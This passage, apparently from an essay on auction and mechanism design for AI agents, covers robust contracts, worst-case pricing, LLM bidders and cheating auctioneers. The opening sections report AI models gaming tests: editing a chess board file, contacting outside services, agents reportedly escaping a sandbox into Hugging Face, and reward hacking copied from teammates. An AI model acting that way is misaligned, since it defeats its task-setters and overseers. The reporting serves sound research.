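Other tests found the same behaviour in earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five of them cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Their cheating rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a solution, wrote code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, and set off a security alert. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 chess test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 couldn't beat the engine it faced, so it edited the file that stored the board.

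In both cases, the permitted moves offered no way to succeed. A strategy-proof auction puts a profit-seeking agent in a somewhat similar position. The agent can't earn more by working harder on its bid, so any further profit has to come from outside the bidding.

Agents also act in unintended ways outside the laboratory. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

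### What the rates mean for a market

The tests are good evidence that AI agents find and use actions their task-setters had not intended, but much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in an auction. Gray Swan's average depends on which 25 scenarios its researchers wrote and how easy they made it to cheat. An auction in which the government checks bidders' identities and takes large deposits leaves fewer openings for cheating than a shared folder does.

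The ranking also shows that a model's willingness to cheat is separate from its ability to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models, yet it cheated least. The AI Security Institute likewise concluded that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on what the model can do. More capable participants may therefore find more of A without using more of it.

One reason a low rate is less reassuring in a market is that an agent that cheats in these tests cheats the person it works for, whereas a bidding agent works for the bidder and might defeat the intentions of the seller. An agent that never deceives its own user could still carry out a legal manoeuvre that the seller hadn't foreseen, such as Pacific Telephone's seminars, and its user might be delighted.

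The other reason is that one participant may be enough to spoil an auction. If each of 100 agents independently had a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat is

$$1-(1-0.008)^{100}\approx 55\%.$$

Real agents aren't independent. Copies of one model may all find the same trick or all miss it, and agents can learn from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% of them cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. These agents were collaborating, and competitors would have more reason to hide a profitable trick. But a market that publishes its bids or trades may reveal the trick anyway.

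Telling agents not to cheat helps only partly. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that strict instructions reduced cheating on security tasks to about a quarter of its previous level. The instructions also shifted some of the remaining cheating from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. A rule against one action leaves the rest of the action set A unchanged.

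### Paying for results when the actions are unknown

Mechanism designers can reasonably reply that a model can include actions the designer doesn't know about. In the best-known example, a principal hires an agent, sees the output but not the work, and pays according to the output. Carroll explains that in textbook versions, the best contract depends on exactly how likely each level of output is under each level of effort. Real contracts are often much simpler, such as linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed fraction of output.

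In *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), Carroll gave a reason to prefer simple, linear contracts. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions but believes there may be any number of others. It judges a contract by the lowest average profit the contract could yield across every set of actions that includes the known ones. Carroll proved that no contract guarantees a higher average profit than the best linear one.

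Suppose the known action costs the agent 25 and produces 50 or 150 with equal probability, so 100 on average. The principal compares a contract that pays half of output with one that pays a bonus of 80 if output reaches 150 and nothing otherwise. The agent also has an action the principal doesn't know about, a free gamble that produces 150 with probability one fifth and nothing otherwise.

| Contract | Agent's net gain from the known action | Agent's net gain from the gamble | Agent chooses | Principal's average profit |
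|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of output | 25 | 15 | known action | 50 |
| Bonus of 80 | 15 | 16 | gamble | 14 |

If the agent had only the known action, the bonus contract would leave the principal with 60, compared with 50 under the linear contract. The bonus contract fails when the gamble is also available, because the gamble earns the agent bonuses while producing little output.

No hidden action can do this much damage to the linear contract. The agent can always net 25 from the known action, so it will choose something else only if that is worth at least 25 to it. Since actions can't have negative costs, its average pay must then be at least 25. The principal keeps as much as it pays out, so it also gets at least 25. More generally, if the known action costs c and produces y on average, a contract that pays the agent a share α guarantees the principal

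$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\alpha y-c),$$

which is largest when α is the square root of c/y. With c = 25 and y = 100, the best share is one half.

Other contracts can't do better because the principal knows only a lower limit on the agent's average pay. This limit guarantees a minimum profit only if the contract ties profit to pay at every level of output, because a hidden gamble could mix outputs in any proportions. For any contract with a useful guarantee, some straight line on or above the graph of pay against output expresses this tie. Raising pay to the line makes the known action more attractive to the agent and so raises the lower limit on its pay. The tie still holds, so the guarantee is at least as good as before. If the line pays the agent for producing nothing, the principal can do better still by removing that fixed payment.

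The result holds however inventive the agent is, but only if output is measured accurately. An agent that can record 1,000 in fictitious sales will collect 500 for them. The result also assumes that no action has a negative cost, which rules out payments from anyone else. If a competitor offered the agent 30 to produce nothing, it would accept, because honest work earns it only 25.

The result is also more useful for an AI that works for the designer than for one that bids against others. The contract works because the agent's income comes from the principal's output. A bidder wants the painting for itself and is trying to keep the price down, so the seller can't make it care about revenue by offering it a share of that price.

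### Listing the actions without knowing who can take them

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies mechanism design directly to AI agents whose abilities are unknown. An agent's type includes the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the state of the world, and how well it can observe that state. The designer asks the agent to report its type and commits to rewards that depend on the report, the action and the state.

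The framework rests on an asymmetry in what agents can pretend. A capable agent can deliberately fail a test, but an incapable one can't pass it, so agents can hide abilities but not fake them. Suppose every agent can draft and send emails, and some can also transfer money. One that can transfer money might claim that it can't, and then do so once the designer has stopped paying attention to transfers. The designer therefore has to deter a false report and a forbidden action in combination. If we leave out uncertainty about the state, the condition is

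$$u_t(a_t)+R(t,a_t)\;\ge\;u_t(a)+R(\hat t,a),$$

where t is the agent's true type, aₜ is the action the designer wants from it, uₜ is its own payoff and R is the reward. The condition must hold for every type t̂ that the agent could claim to be and for every action a that it can really take. The rewards for agents who claim they can't transfer money must therefore still cover transfers. A reward of minus infinity is possible and amounts to a ban.

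Bergemann and colleagues place this treatment of unknown actions in the spirit of Carroll's 2015 paper, but their assumptions differ. Their designer weighs the possible types by probability instead of preparing for the worst one. It also has to observe which action the agent took, whereas Carroll's principal needs to see only the output. The designer doesn't know which actions a given agent can take, but it starts from what they call a "known finite universe" of actions. A seller could put Ada's forgery story on that list and set a penalty for it, but one who hadn't thought of it would have no guarantee against it.

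## The view that worst-case design gives up too much

People who hold this view think the designer gives the worst case too much weight, whereas those who worry about omitted actions think the designer has prepared for too few cases. Designers usually know something about the participants, if only from past sales, and a rule chosen for the worst case can do badly in the cases they have good reason to expect. The same trade-off arises when designers give up value to resist false names or collusion, or to remove speed advantages by batching orders.

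### What three worst-case criteria choose

Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, shows how much depends on the way a designer measures the worst case. A seller has one item and one buyer, whose value could be anything from 1 to 100. The seller names a price, possibly at random, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. Let V(M, c) again measure performance, here by average revenue, and write V\*(c) for the most that a seller who knew the case could earn. The seller might maximise the lowest revenue, maximise the lowest share of what was attainable, or minimise the largest shortfall from it, which economists call regret:

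$$\max_M \min_c V(M,c),\qquad \max_M \min_c \frac{V(M,c)}{V^*(c)},\qquad \min_M \max_c\,\big[V^*(c)-V(M,c)\big].$$

A seller who maximises the lowest revenue charges 1, the buyer's lowest possible value.

To guarantee the largest share, the seller charges 1 with probability ρ = 1/(1 + ln 100), about 18%, and otherwise draws a price between 1 and 100 with density ρ/p at each price p. A buyer with value v then pays on average

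$$\rho+\int_1^v p\cdot\frac{\rho}{p}\,dp=\rho v,$$

so the seller gets 18% of the buyer's value whatever it is. No pricing rule guarantees a larger share.

The seller minimises regret by drawing a random price between 100/e (about 37) and 100, with density 1/p. A buyer with a value below 37 never buys, so the seller forgoes less than 37. A buyer with a higher value v pays v − 37 on average, so the seller forgoes 37.

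Suppose the seller has good records showing that values are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. The best price is then 50. The last column of the table gives each rule's average revenue if the records are right.

| Pricing rule | Lowest revenue | Lowest share | Largest regret | Average revenue if the records are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 | 1 |
| Random price, best share | 0.18 | 18% | 82 | 9 |
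| Random price, least regret | 0 | 0% | 37 | 20 |
| Price of 50 | 0 | 0% | 50 | 25 |

In its simplest form, the critics' complaint is that a seller who charges 1 gives up 96% of expected revenue to protect against a case where the seller could earn only 1.

The criteria lead to different rules because their worst cases differ. Revenue is lowest when the buyer's value is 1. Regret is largest when the most revenue can be lost, so minimising it means concentrating on buyers with high values. The share treats all values alike, and Hartline prefers it when the designer doesn't know whether the stakes are small or large. If values can be arbitrarily close to zero, no rule guarantees any revenue, and if they have no upper limit, no rule limits regret. But the best guaranteed share also shrinks as the range widens, to about 10% for values from 1 to 10,000.

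Some economists object that a share depends on what counts as zero, even though adding a constant to everyone's payoff changes nobody's behaviour. Hartline replies that these problems have a natural zero, which is no sale. A seller may not have to choose a single criterion, since *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) argues that a pricing rule can aim to do reasonably well on all three.

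### One buyer and one seller

Worst-case design gives up the most when both sides of a trade have private information. Suppose Gil owns a piano that is worth 4 to him and 10 to Hana, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. A sale would create a total gain of 6.

Under VCG, Hana pays what the piano is worth to Gil, 4, and Gil receives what it is worth to Hana, 10. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both, and the sale goes ahead exactly when Hana values the piano more than Gil does. But the operator has to cover the difference of 6, which equals the whole gain from the trade.

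Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a designer can't avoid this problem even by relying on equilibrium play and a known distribution of values. Under mild conditions, no mechanism can bring about every worthwhile trade if people join voluntarily and there is no subsidy. Part of the loss would therefore occur even without worst-case design. Economists call the gains from making every worthwhile trade the first best. The second best is the most that a designer who knows the distributions can achieve without a subsidy, given the participants' incentives. Hartline reports a 2026 proof that the second best is always at least half the first best if the two values are independent.

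Requiring dominant strategies gives up more. If everything the buyer pays goes to the seller, the only voluntary dominant-strategy mechanisms are posted prices, possibly drawn at random, which the two sides accept or refuse. A price of 5 works for Gil and Hana, but Gil would refuse it if the piano were worth 6 to him.

For some distributions, every posted price captures only a small share of the gains from trade. Suppose values and costs run from 0 to 10, and each increase of 1 in the price divides the share of willing buyers by e (about 2.7) and multiplies the share of willing sellers by e. The share of pairs who would both accept, s, is then the same at every price. A pair's gain is the width of the range of prices that both would accept, so the average first-best gain across all pairs is 10s. At any single price, only a share s of pairs trade, and the buyer and seller in those pairs each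 gain at most 1 on average, so the average gain across all pairs is at most 2s. So no price captures more than a fifth of the first-best gains. With a range from 0 to 100, the limit is a fiftieth. Liad Blumrosen and Shahar Dobzinski used a family of distributions with this property to prove that posted prices cannot guarantee any fixed share of the gains.

A defender of posted prices can reply that such distributions are strange. In the example with a range of 10, only about one pair in 2,000 could gain from trading. Preston McAfee showed that if the median seller's cost is no higher than the median buyer's value, any price between the two medians captures at least half the first-best gains. But to choose such a price, the designer has to know roughly where the medians are.

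Posted prices also look better if we count the item's value to a seller who keeps it. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2026) proves that, by this measure, the best price for a given pair of distributions always secures at least 73.8% of the first best. If a piano is worth 90 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, a failed sale loses all of the gain from trade but only a tenth of the value.

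A designer might also charge the buyer more than the seller receives and throw the difference away. In *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) found that, for some distributions, a randomised dominant-strategy mechanism that burns money this way leaves both traders far better off than any posted price. But they also proved that no such mechanism guarantees a fixed share of the first-best gains.

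The problem shrinks quickly as the market grows. In 1992 McAfee designed a dominant-strategy mechanism that gives up at most one trade, the least valuable. Suppose three buyers value a piano at 10, 9 and 7, and three sellers value theirs at 2, 3 and 6. All three trades are worthwhile, and together they gain 8 + 6 + 1 = 15. In the simplest version of the mechanism, the buyer at 7 and the seller at 6 drop out, and their values set the prices. The other two buyers pay 7 each and the other two sellers receive 6 each. Nobody who trades can affect their own price, the operator has 2 left over instead of a deficit, and the remaining trades achieve 14 of the possible 15. With k worthwhile trades, the mechanism guarantees a share of 1 − 1/k of the possible gain, which is zero for Gil and Hana because they have only one trade to make.

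### Letting the participants use what they know

Gil and Hana can do better if the designer relies on them to know things it doesn't. In the random-proposer mechanism, a coin toss decides which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other, so the designer doesn't need to know anything about their values. If the values are independent and both play an equilibrium, the mechanism secures at least half the second-best gains, whatever the distributions of the values.

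A participant gains at least as much by making the offer as it would under any other mechanism, including the second-best one. Each participant makes the offer half the time, so together they average at least half of what the second-best mechanism would give them. Hartline also reports a guarantee of 1/e, about 37%, of the first best.

A truthful direct mechanism, in which Gil and Hana report only their own values and honesty is an equilibrium under every distribution, guarantees no share at all. Suppose one did make every worthwhile trade with at least some probability ρ, and that the probability is exactly ρ when Gil's value is 4 and Hana's is 10. Hana could claim a value just above 4. She would still get the piano with probability at least ρ, and because participation is voluntary, she would pay no more than about 4 for it. Honesty must therefore gain her at least 6ρ. Gil could claim a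 value just below 10, so honesty must gain him at least 6ρ too. Together they must gain at least 12ρ, but a trade worth 6 that happens with probability ρ creates only 6ρ, so ρ must be zero.

Hartline uses the term "revelation gap" for the share of the guarantee that a designer loses by using only truthful direct mechanisms. Here the designer loses the whole guarantee. The revelation principle doesn't help, because it requires the designer to carry out each participant's strategy on its behalf. The designer can't do that, because the best offer depends on the distribution of the other side's values, which the designer doesn't know.

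The designer has therefore made the mechanism robust to unknown distributions by relying on the participants' behaviour. Suppose Hana makes the offer, and Gil's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Her best offer is 5, which he accepts half the time, and the average gain is 3.75 out of a possible 5. The average gain falls to 1.8 if she offers 2 because she wrongly thinks most pianos are worth very little to their owners, a mistake the proof assumes she doesn't make.

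A superhuman strategist wouldn't make it either, so using one doesn't necessarily reduce the total gain. If Gil uses an AI system that can tell Hana would pay 10, the system asks for 10. Every worthwhile trade then goes ahead when he proposes, but Hana gains nothing from any of them. With a posted price, the same prediction wouldn't have helped him.

The proof also assumes that the other participant accepts any offer that leaves it better off. An AI agent might be able to commit to refusing some of those offers. If Gil knows that Hana's software refuses every price above 7, he won't ask for more. But if the piano is worth 8 to him, he won't sell it for 7 either, and they miss a worthwhile trade.

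The mechanism does limit how deeply participants have to reason. Börgers and Li (2017) call a mechanism strategically simple if each participant needs to consider only the others' preferences and can assume that they act rationally. A take-it-or-leave-it offer qualifies because Hana has to estimate what the piano is worth to Gil but doesn't have to work out what he believes about her. A participant that can reason ten levels deep therefore gains nothing from the last nine, although one that estimates values better still has an advantage.

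### Where the cost is small

Defenders of worst-case design reply that the loss is often modest, and their best example is the second-price auction. A seller who knows the distribution of bidders' values can usually raise revenue by setting a reserve price, below which it refuses to sell. *Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction* (2015) points out that without this knowledge, any fixed reserve above zero risks earning nothing, since all the bidders' values may fall below it. The fixed reserve that guarantees the largest share of what an informed seller could earn is therefore zero.

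Even with no reserve, the auction guarantees at least 1 − 1/n of the best possible average revenue from n bidders. This holds for a single item and at least two bidders whose values are independent draws from the same regular distribution. A distribution is regular if the curve of revenue from a single buyer, plotted against the probability of a sale, never bends upwards. The result uses Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer's theorem that, under these conditions, attracting one more bidder raises average revenue at least as much as setting the ideal reserve.

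The true loss is often much smaller than the guarantee allows. The table compares the two when values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in which case the ideal reserve is one half.

| Bidders | Guaranteed share of the best revenue | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.99% |

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019) make this point more generally in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*. They note that a mechanism that guarantees 50% of the optimum may well achieve 90% on typical inputs, and that the perfect mechanism is often unavailable. When bidders' values come from different distributions, the revenue-maximising auction needs a detailed model of each bidder and sometimes gives the item to a lower bidder.

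But the second-price auction also does worst when bidders differ. If one bidder values an item at 100 and the other at 1, the auction earns 1. *Prior-Independent Auctions for Heterogeneous Bidders* (2022) notes that the auction guarantees no share of the best possible revenue without conditions on the distributions of bidders' values. Bidders differ in this way when one company's AI lets it make far more use of the item than anyone else could.

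Rules that use the designer's knowledge can also be fragile. Carroll gives the example of a seller who believes that a buyer's value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best price is 2, which earns 4/3 on average. If the middle value is really 1.99, the middle buyer refuses and the average falls to 2/3. Kristóf Madarász and Andrea Prat found that a seller can protect itself by giving back a small fraction of its profit. With a rebate of 5%, the effective price is 1.90, the middle buyer accepts, and the seller earns about 1.27. This protects only against small errors in the seller's model.

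### Rules that tie in the worst case

Critics also object that the max-min criterion, which maximises the lowest payoff, often does not determine which rule to choose. Suppose three rules earn the following amounts in a bad, a middling and a good year.

| Rule | Bad year | Middling year | Good year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 9 |

All three guarantee 1, so the criterion ranks them equally. But B dominates A, meaning that B is never worse and sometimes better, so nobody should choose A.

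Tilman Börgers showed in 2017 that this happens in one of the main arguments for strategy-proof auctions, Chung and Ely's result about guaranteed revenue across all possible beliefs. Börgers, Li and Wang explain in *Undominated Mechanisms* (2024) that every dominant-strategy mechanism in that setting is dominated, because the seller can add side bets. If two bidders hold incompatible beliefs, each may expect to win the same bet, and the seller can charge them for placing it. Carroll accepts the point but thinks the simpler mechanism is often still worth studying.

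A superhuman strategist makes the side bets less attractive. The bets raise money only when participants disagree, and a participant who bets against a much better forecaster will usually lose. Adding them would also bring back the reward for prediction that the dominant strategy had removed.

Other improvements don't have this drawback. Börgers and colleagues take an auction with two bidders and a random reserve price. When the seller doesn't know how the bidders' values are related, this auction has the best guarantee among standard dominant-strategy auctions. If both bidders value the item at 0.3, the reserve is low enough for a sale only 40% of the time, and the item then sells for 0.3. The seller can raise the chance of a sale in such a tie to 80% without giving either bidder a reason to lie. This doubles the revenue from such ties without changing revenue in any other case.

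Removing dominated rules still leaves B and C in the table. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, proposes comparing the worst cases first, then the second-worst, and so on. B wins because its second-worst result is 3 and C's is 2. In standard models of sales and auctions, the strictest form of this test selects rules that always give the item to whoever values it most. The test works less well for a public good, such as a bridge that everyone can use. In a large group, the rule it selects is likely to build the bridge only if nearly everyone values it highly.

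Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026), in *Robust Procurement*, use the designer's estimate to break the tie. The designer shortlists the rules with the best guarantee, then picks the one with the highest expected payoff. If a good year has probability one half and the other two a quarter each, B earns 3 on average and C earns 5.25, so the designer picks C. Mishra and colleagues apply the method to a government that buys from a supplier whose costs it doesn't know. If only the costs are uncertain, the result is the classical contract with a minimum quantity added, which protects the government if high costs are more common than it expected.

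This method helps only when several rules tie for the best guarantee. In the pricing example with values from 1 to 100, the only rule on the shortlist is a price of 1. Mishra and colleagues also consider a looser shortlist of rules that reach some fraction of the best guarantee. If the seller accepts half of the best guarantee, the best rule is to charge 1 or 50 with equal probability. The guarantee falls from 1 to 0.5, but if the seller's records are right, average revenue rises from 1 to about 13. This is a strong argument against insisting on the full guarantee.

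### Whether tuning gives an AI a target

Using data is also risky, because participants may be able to influence it. Suppose a seller learns from past sales that buyers' values are spread evenly between 1 and 100 and therefore charges 50. If one buyer's AI agent accounts for most of those sales and acts as though every value were 20% lower, the seller will conclude that the best price is about 40. A seller who always charges 1 doesn't use sales data, so the agent has nothing to manipulate. *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (2025) describes a line of research on bidders who distort their bids in this way to get better results later, a problem that grows with repeated play.

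Tuning a rule to data creates this weakness only when participants can affect the data that set their own prices. A second-price auction, for example, adapts to demand, but a bidder can't influence its own price unless it also bids under another name. A worst-case rule can have the same weakness. The seller who charges 1 must have learned that values don't go below 1, and an agent that could persuade the seller otherwise would get a lower price.

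Researchers could settle the question for a particular market by running the same sales under a tuned rule and a worst-case rule, telling AI buyers how the seller sets its prices, and giving them time to adapt. They would also vary how capable the buyers are and how much of the data each one supplies. The tuned rule is better if it loses less revenue to manipulation than the worst-case rule gives up from the start. In the pricing example, the buyers would have to push the price from 50 almost down to 1 before the tuned rule did worse. In an auction with ten similar bidders, the ideal reserve adds only about 0.01% to revenue, so even slight manipulation could outweigh that gain.

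## The view that simple and transparent formats leave less to attack

A buyer who faces a fixed price can only accept or refuse it, however capable its software is. Advocates of simple formats think simplicity is worth some lost revenue for two reasons. First, it helps participants who might reason badly see that honesty is their best strategy. Second, a format with few moves, few timing choices and little operator discretion gives everyone fewer ways to interfere with the outcome, including participants who reason very well.

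### Making the best strategy easy to see

In the sealed second-price auction, Bo values the painting at 9. If he bids 9, his worst outcome is to lose and gain 0. If he bids 11, his best outcome is that nobody else bids and he gets the painting for nothing, a gain of 9. To see that bidding 11 is no better than bidding 9, Bo has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid, because comparing only these two extremes makes the higher bid look better.

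Bo doesn't have to do this work in an ascending clock auction. The price rises from zero, bidders quit when they like, and the last one left wins and pays the price at which the last rival quit. Bo values the item at 9. When the price is 6, quitting gives him 0, and planning to stay until 9 gives him at least 0. Once the price passes 9, quitting still gives him 0, and staying can't give him more.

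Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned this difference into a definition. A strategy s is obviously dominant if, for every other strategy s′ and at every point where the two first differ,

$$\min_{r}\,u(s,r)\;\ge\;\max_{r}\,u(s',r),$$

where r covers everything the other participants might do, given that play has reached that point. Ordinary dominance compares s and s′ for each r separately. A mechanism that gives every participant an obviously dominant strategy is obviously strategy-proof. Li proved that these strategies are exactly the ones a person can recognise as dominant by knowing which results can follow each action, without working out how the results of different actions match up.

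Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. Some groups bid for money prizes in sealed second-price auctions, and others in clock auctions. The groups also shared out four small cash prizes, either by submitting ranked lists in advance or by taking turns to pick. Honest play is a dominant strategy in all these games, but it is obviously dominant only in the clock auctions and when players take turns.

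| Measure of error | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games with the wrong result | 36% | 7% |

The errors in the sealed auctions were large compared with the winner's expected profit, which was only about $4 if everyone bid correctly. In the prize games, the students only had to put four sums of money in order, yet 29% of their lists contained a mistake.

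Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, doubts that obviousness explains the whole difference. A clock also breaks one hard choice into many easy ones, because at each price the bidder only has to compare quitting now with staying one step longer. Zhang cites an experiment where people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock act on it. Their best strategy was no more obvious than in an ordinary sealed auction, but this format still produced about half of the clock's advantage. Live bidding added another 12%, which was not statistically significant, and the rest came from showing bidders when their rivals quit.

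Zhang also notes that the definition can classify a very hard game as simple. If White has a winning strategy in chess, that strategy is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win, but knowing this doesn't help anyone beat a chess program.

### Why AI bidders need less help

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared the two auction formats using four language models. Each auction had three bidders with values from $0 to $49. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value, with negative figures for bids that were too low.

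| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock helped every model, and helped the worst bidder most. In sealed auctions, telling the models that a bid determines whether they win and not what they pay reduced the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about their opponents' bids raised it from $3.16 to $3.93.

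Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes. An appendix covers GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose sealed bids were off by an average of 3 cents. Neither the explanations nor describing the auction as a clock auction reduced that error.

Wording still affected one of the stronger models. When the researchers described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfectly honest bids to an average error of $8.70. In many cases it treated the auction as a first-price auction and correctly derived the best bid for that format. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

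This reason for simplicity therefore weakens as AI improves. A clock auction still helps people who bid for themselves, and clear wording still matters, but neither restrains a participant that already knows its dominant strategy.

### Economy of mechanism

The second reason comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list "economy of mechanism" among their principles for secure design, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the flaws that let intruders in, because ordinary users don't try to break in. Designers have to inspect every part of the system instead, and they can do that only if it is small. Similarly, years of honest bidding reveal little about what a dishonest bidder could do.

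Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Secrecy is an especially weak defence against an AI agent that can place many small bids and work out an unpublished rule from the results, and it prevents honest participants from checking the rule themselves.

Operators sometimes misunderstand even their own rules. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) gives two cases: the US programme that matches new doctors with hospitals, and Google's early advertising auctions. In each, the operator wrongly presented its mechanism as strategy-proof, apparently by mistake.

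Google's format ranked advertisers by bid and charged each one roughly the next bid down. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 90. A click is worth 10 to Ada, and her rivals bid 9 and 4. If she bids 10, she takes the top position, pays 9 a click and gains 100. If she bids 8, she takes the second position, pays 4 a click and gains 540. Here, an advertiser who believed the company and bid the true value of a click would have missed most of the profit available to one who analysed the rules.

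### Comparing attack surfaces

A system's attack surface is every point where a participant can act on it to change the outcome. The table compares four formats. Governments use the most complicated of them, the simultaneous multi-round auction, to sell spectrum licences. All the licences are on sale at once, bidders can raise the highest bid on any of them in each round, and the sale ends after a round with no new bids.

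| Format | Messages | Timing choices | Information released | Operator's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price | yes or no | when to buy | the price | the price and when to change it |
| Sealed second-price auction | one bid | when to submit it | who won, and perhaps the price | the reserve, which bids to admit, and what to report as the second-highest bid |
| Ascending clock | stay or quit, at every price | when to quit | the current price, and perhaps who is left | the reserve, the clock's speed, and claims about who is left |
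| Simultaneous multi-round auction | bids on any set of licences, and sometimes withdrawals | which licences to bid on in which round | the highest bids after each round, and perhaps the bidders' names | minimum increases, length of rounds, and rules that force bidders to stay active |

With ten licences, a bidder in the simultaneous auction can choose among 1,024 sets of licences to bid on in each round. Over 50 rounds, that allows about 10¹⁵⁰ sequences, before counting the choice of how much to bid. Nobody can test them all, and the auction has no dominant strategy that would make testing unnecessary.

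The number of possible messages can also be a misleading measure of how much there is to attack. A sealed bid might be any of thousands of amounts, but one proof covers them all. A simpler format helps more with timing, information and the operator's conduct, which the proof doesn't cover.

A small rule about timing can change how AI agents behave. Shah and colleagues ran a marketplace like eBay with GPT-4o as the bidders. When each auction ended at a fixed time, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last period, compared with only 7% when a late bid extended the auction.

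The two reasons for simplicity can favour different formats. A clock auction makes the best strategy easier to see than a sealed-bid auction does, but it also gives bidders more occasions to act and more information about each other. A designer might therefore choose a clock auction to help confused people but sealed bids to guard against superhuman AI bidders. A posted price does well on both counts, but it often earns less and misses worthwhile trades.

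### An operator who cheats unseen

A sealed second-price auction gives its operator an easy way to cheat. Suppose Ada bids 10 for a painting and the only other bid is Cy's 4. Under the rules, she pays 4. But the auctioneer can tell her that someone else bid 9.90 and charge her that, and nothing she sees will reveal the lie.

Akbarpour and Li (2020) collected real examples of auctioneers cheating in *Credible Auctions*. A Connecticut auctioneer admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. Some online advertising exchanges raised their minimum prices after the bids had arrived. If Ada expects such cheating, she faces the same guesswork as in a first-price auction.

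Akbarpour and Li call an operator's departure from the rules safe if each bidder could have seen the same thing under an operator who followed the rules, given different values for the other bidders. A mechanism is credible if no safe departure is more profitable for the operator than following the rules. In a static auction, each bidder acts once, without seeing what the others have done. Akbarpour and Li proved that no revenue-maximizing auction is static, strategy-proof and credible at once.

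| Auction with the best reserve price | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

The theorem covers the sale of one item to bidders whose values are independent draws from the same regular distribution. Only the winner pays. The operator wants revenue and talks to each bidder privately. Under these conditions, a bidder can have a dominant strategy only if its payment depends on the other bids. An operator that collects all the bids before naming that payment can exaggerate the other bids.

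The ascending auction avoids this problem because the operator never learns how high the winner would have gone. Suppose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so the best reserve is 5. Every rival has quit by the time the price reaches 6, and only Ada remains. The operator could pretend that a rival is still bidding and let the price rise to q, but it knows only that Ada's value is between 6 and 10. Its average revenue would be

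$$q\cdot\frac{10-q}{4},$$

which is 6 if it stops at once and 5.25 if it pushes the price to 7. The fake rival therefore costs the operator money. Without a reserve, the operator would cheat. If the last real rival quit at 2, pretending until the price reached 5 would raise average revenue from 2 to about 3.1.

The first-price auction is less secure than the table suggests. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives the seller a private cost, such as the value of keeping a house. In its example, each of two bidders values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with no cost should set a reserve of 1, and one with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2. Suppose a seller with no cost collects a bid of 1.67 from the first bidder, then tells the second that the reserve is 2. The second bidder pays 2 half the time, and otherwise the seller still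 has the first bid. The seller's average revenue rises to 1.83, and neither bidder can detect the lie.

Banchio and colleagues proved that with private costs, no static auction can be both credible and as profitable as possible, but an ascending auction can. The first-price auction becomes credible again if the seller publicly announces the reserve, unless the seller first makes a deal with one bidder.

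Publishing every bid would let bidders check the price, if they could tell the bids were genuine. But it would also expose the winner to outsiders' demands, as in Rothkopf's example of the construction firm.

### What cryptographic commitments change

*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) presents a way to keep the second-price rule without trusting the auctioneer. It uses commitments, the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes. Nobody else can read the bid inside until the bidder opens the commitment, and the bidder can't change it. In the first round, each bidder sends a commitment to the auctioneer, who forwards it to all the others. In the second round, the bidders open their commitments, and the auctioneer forwards the bids.

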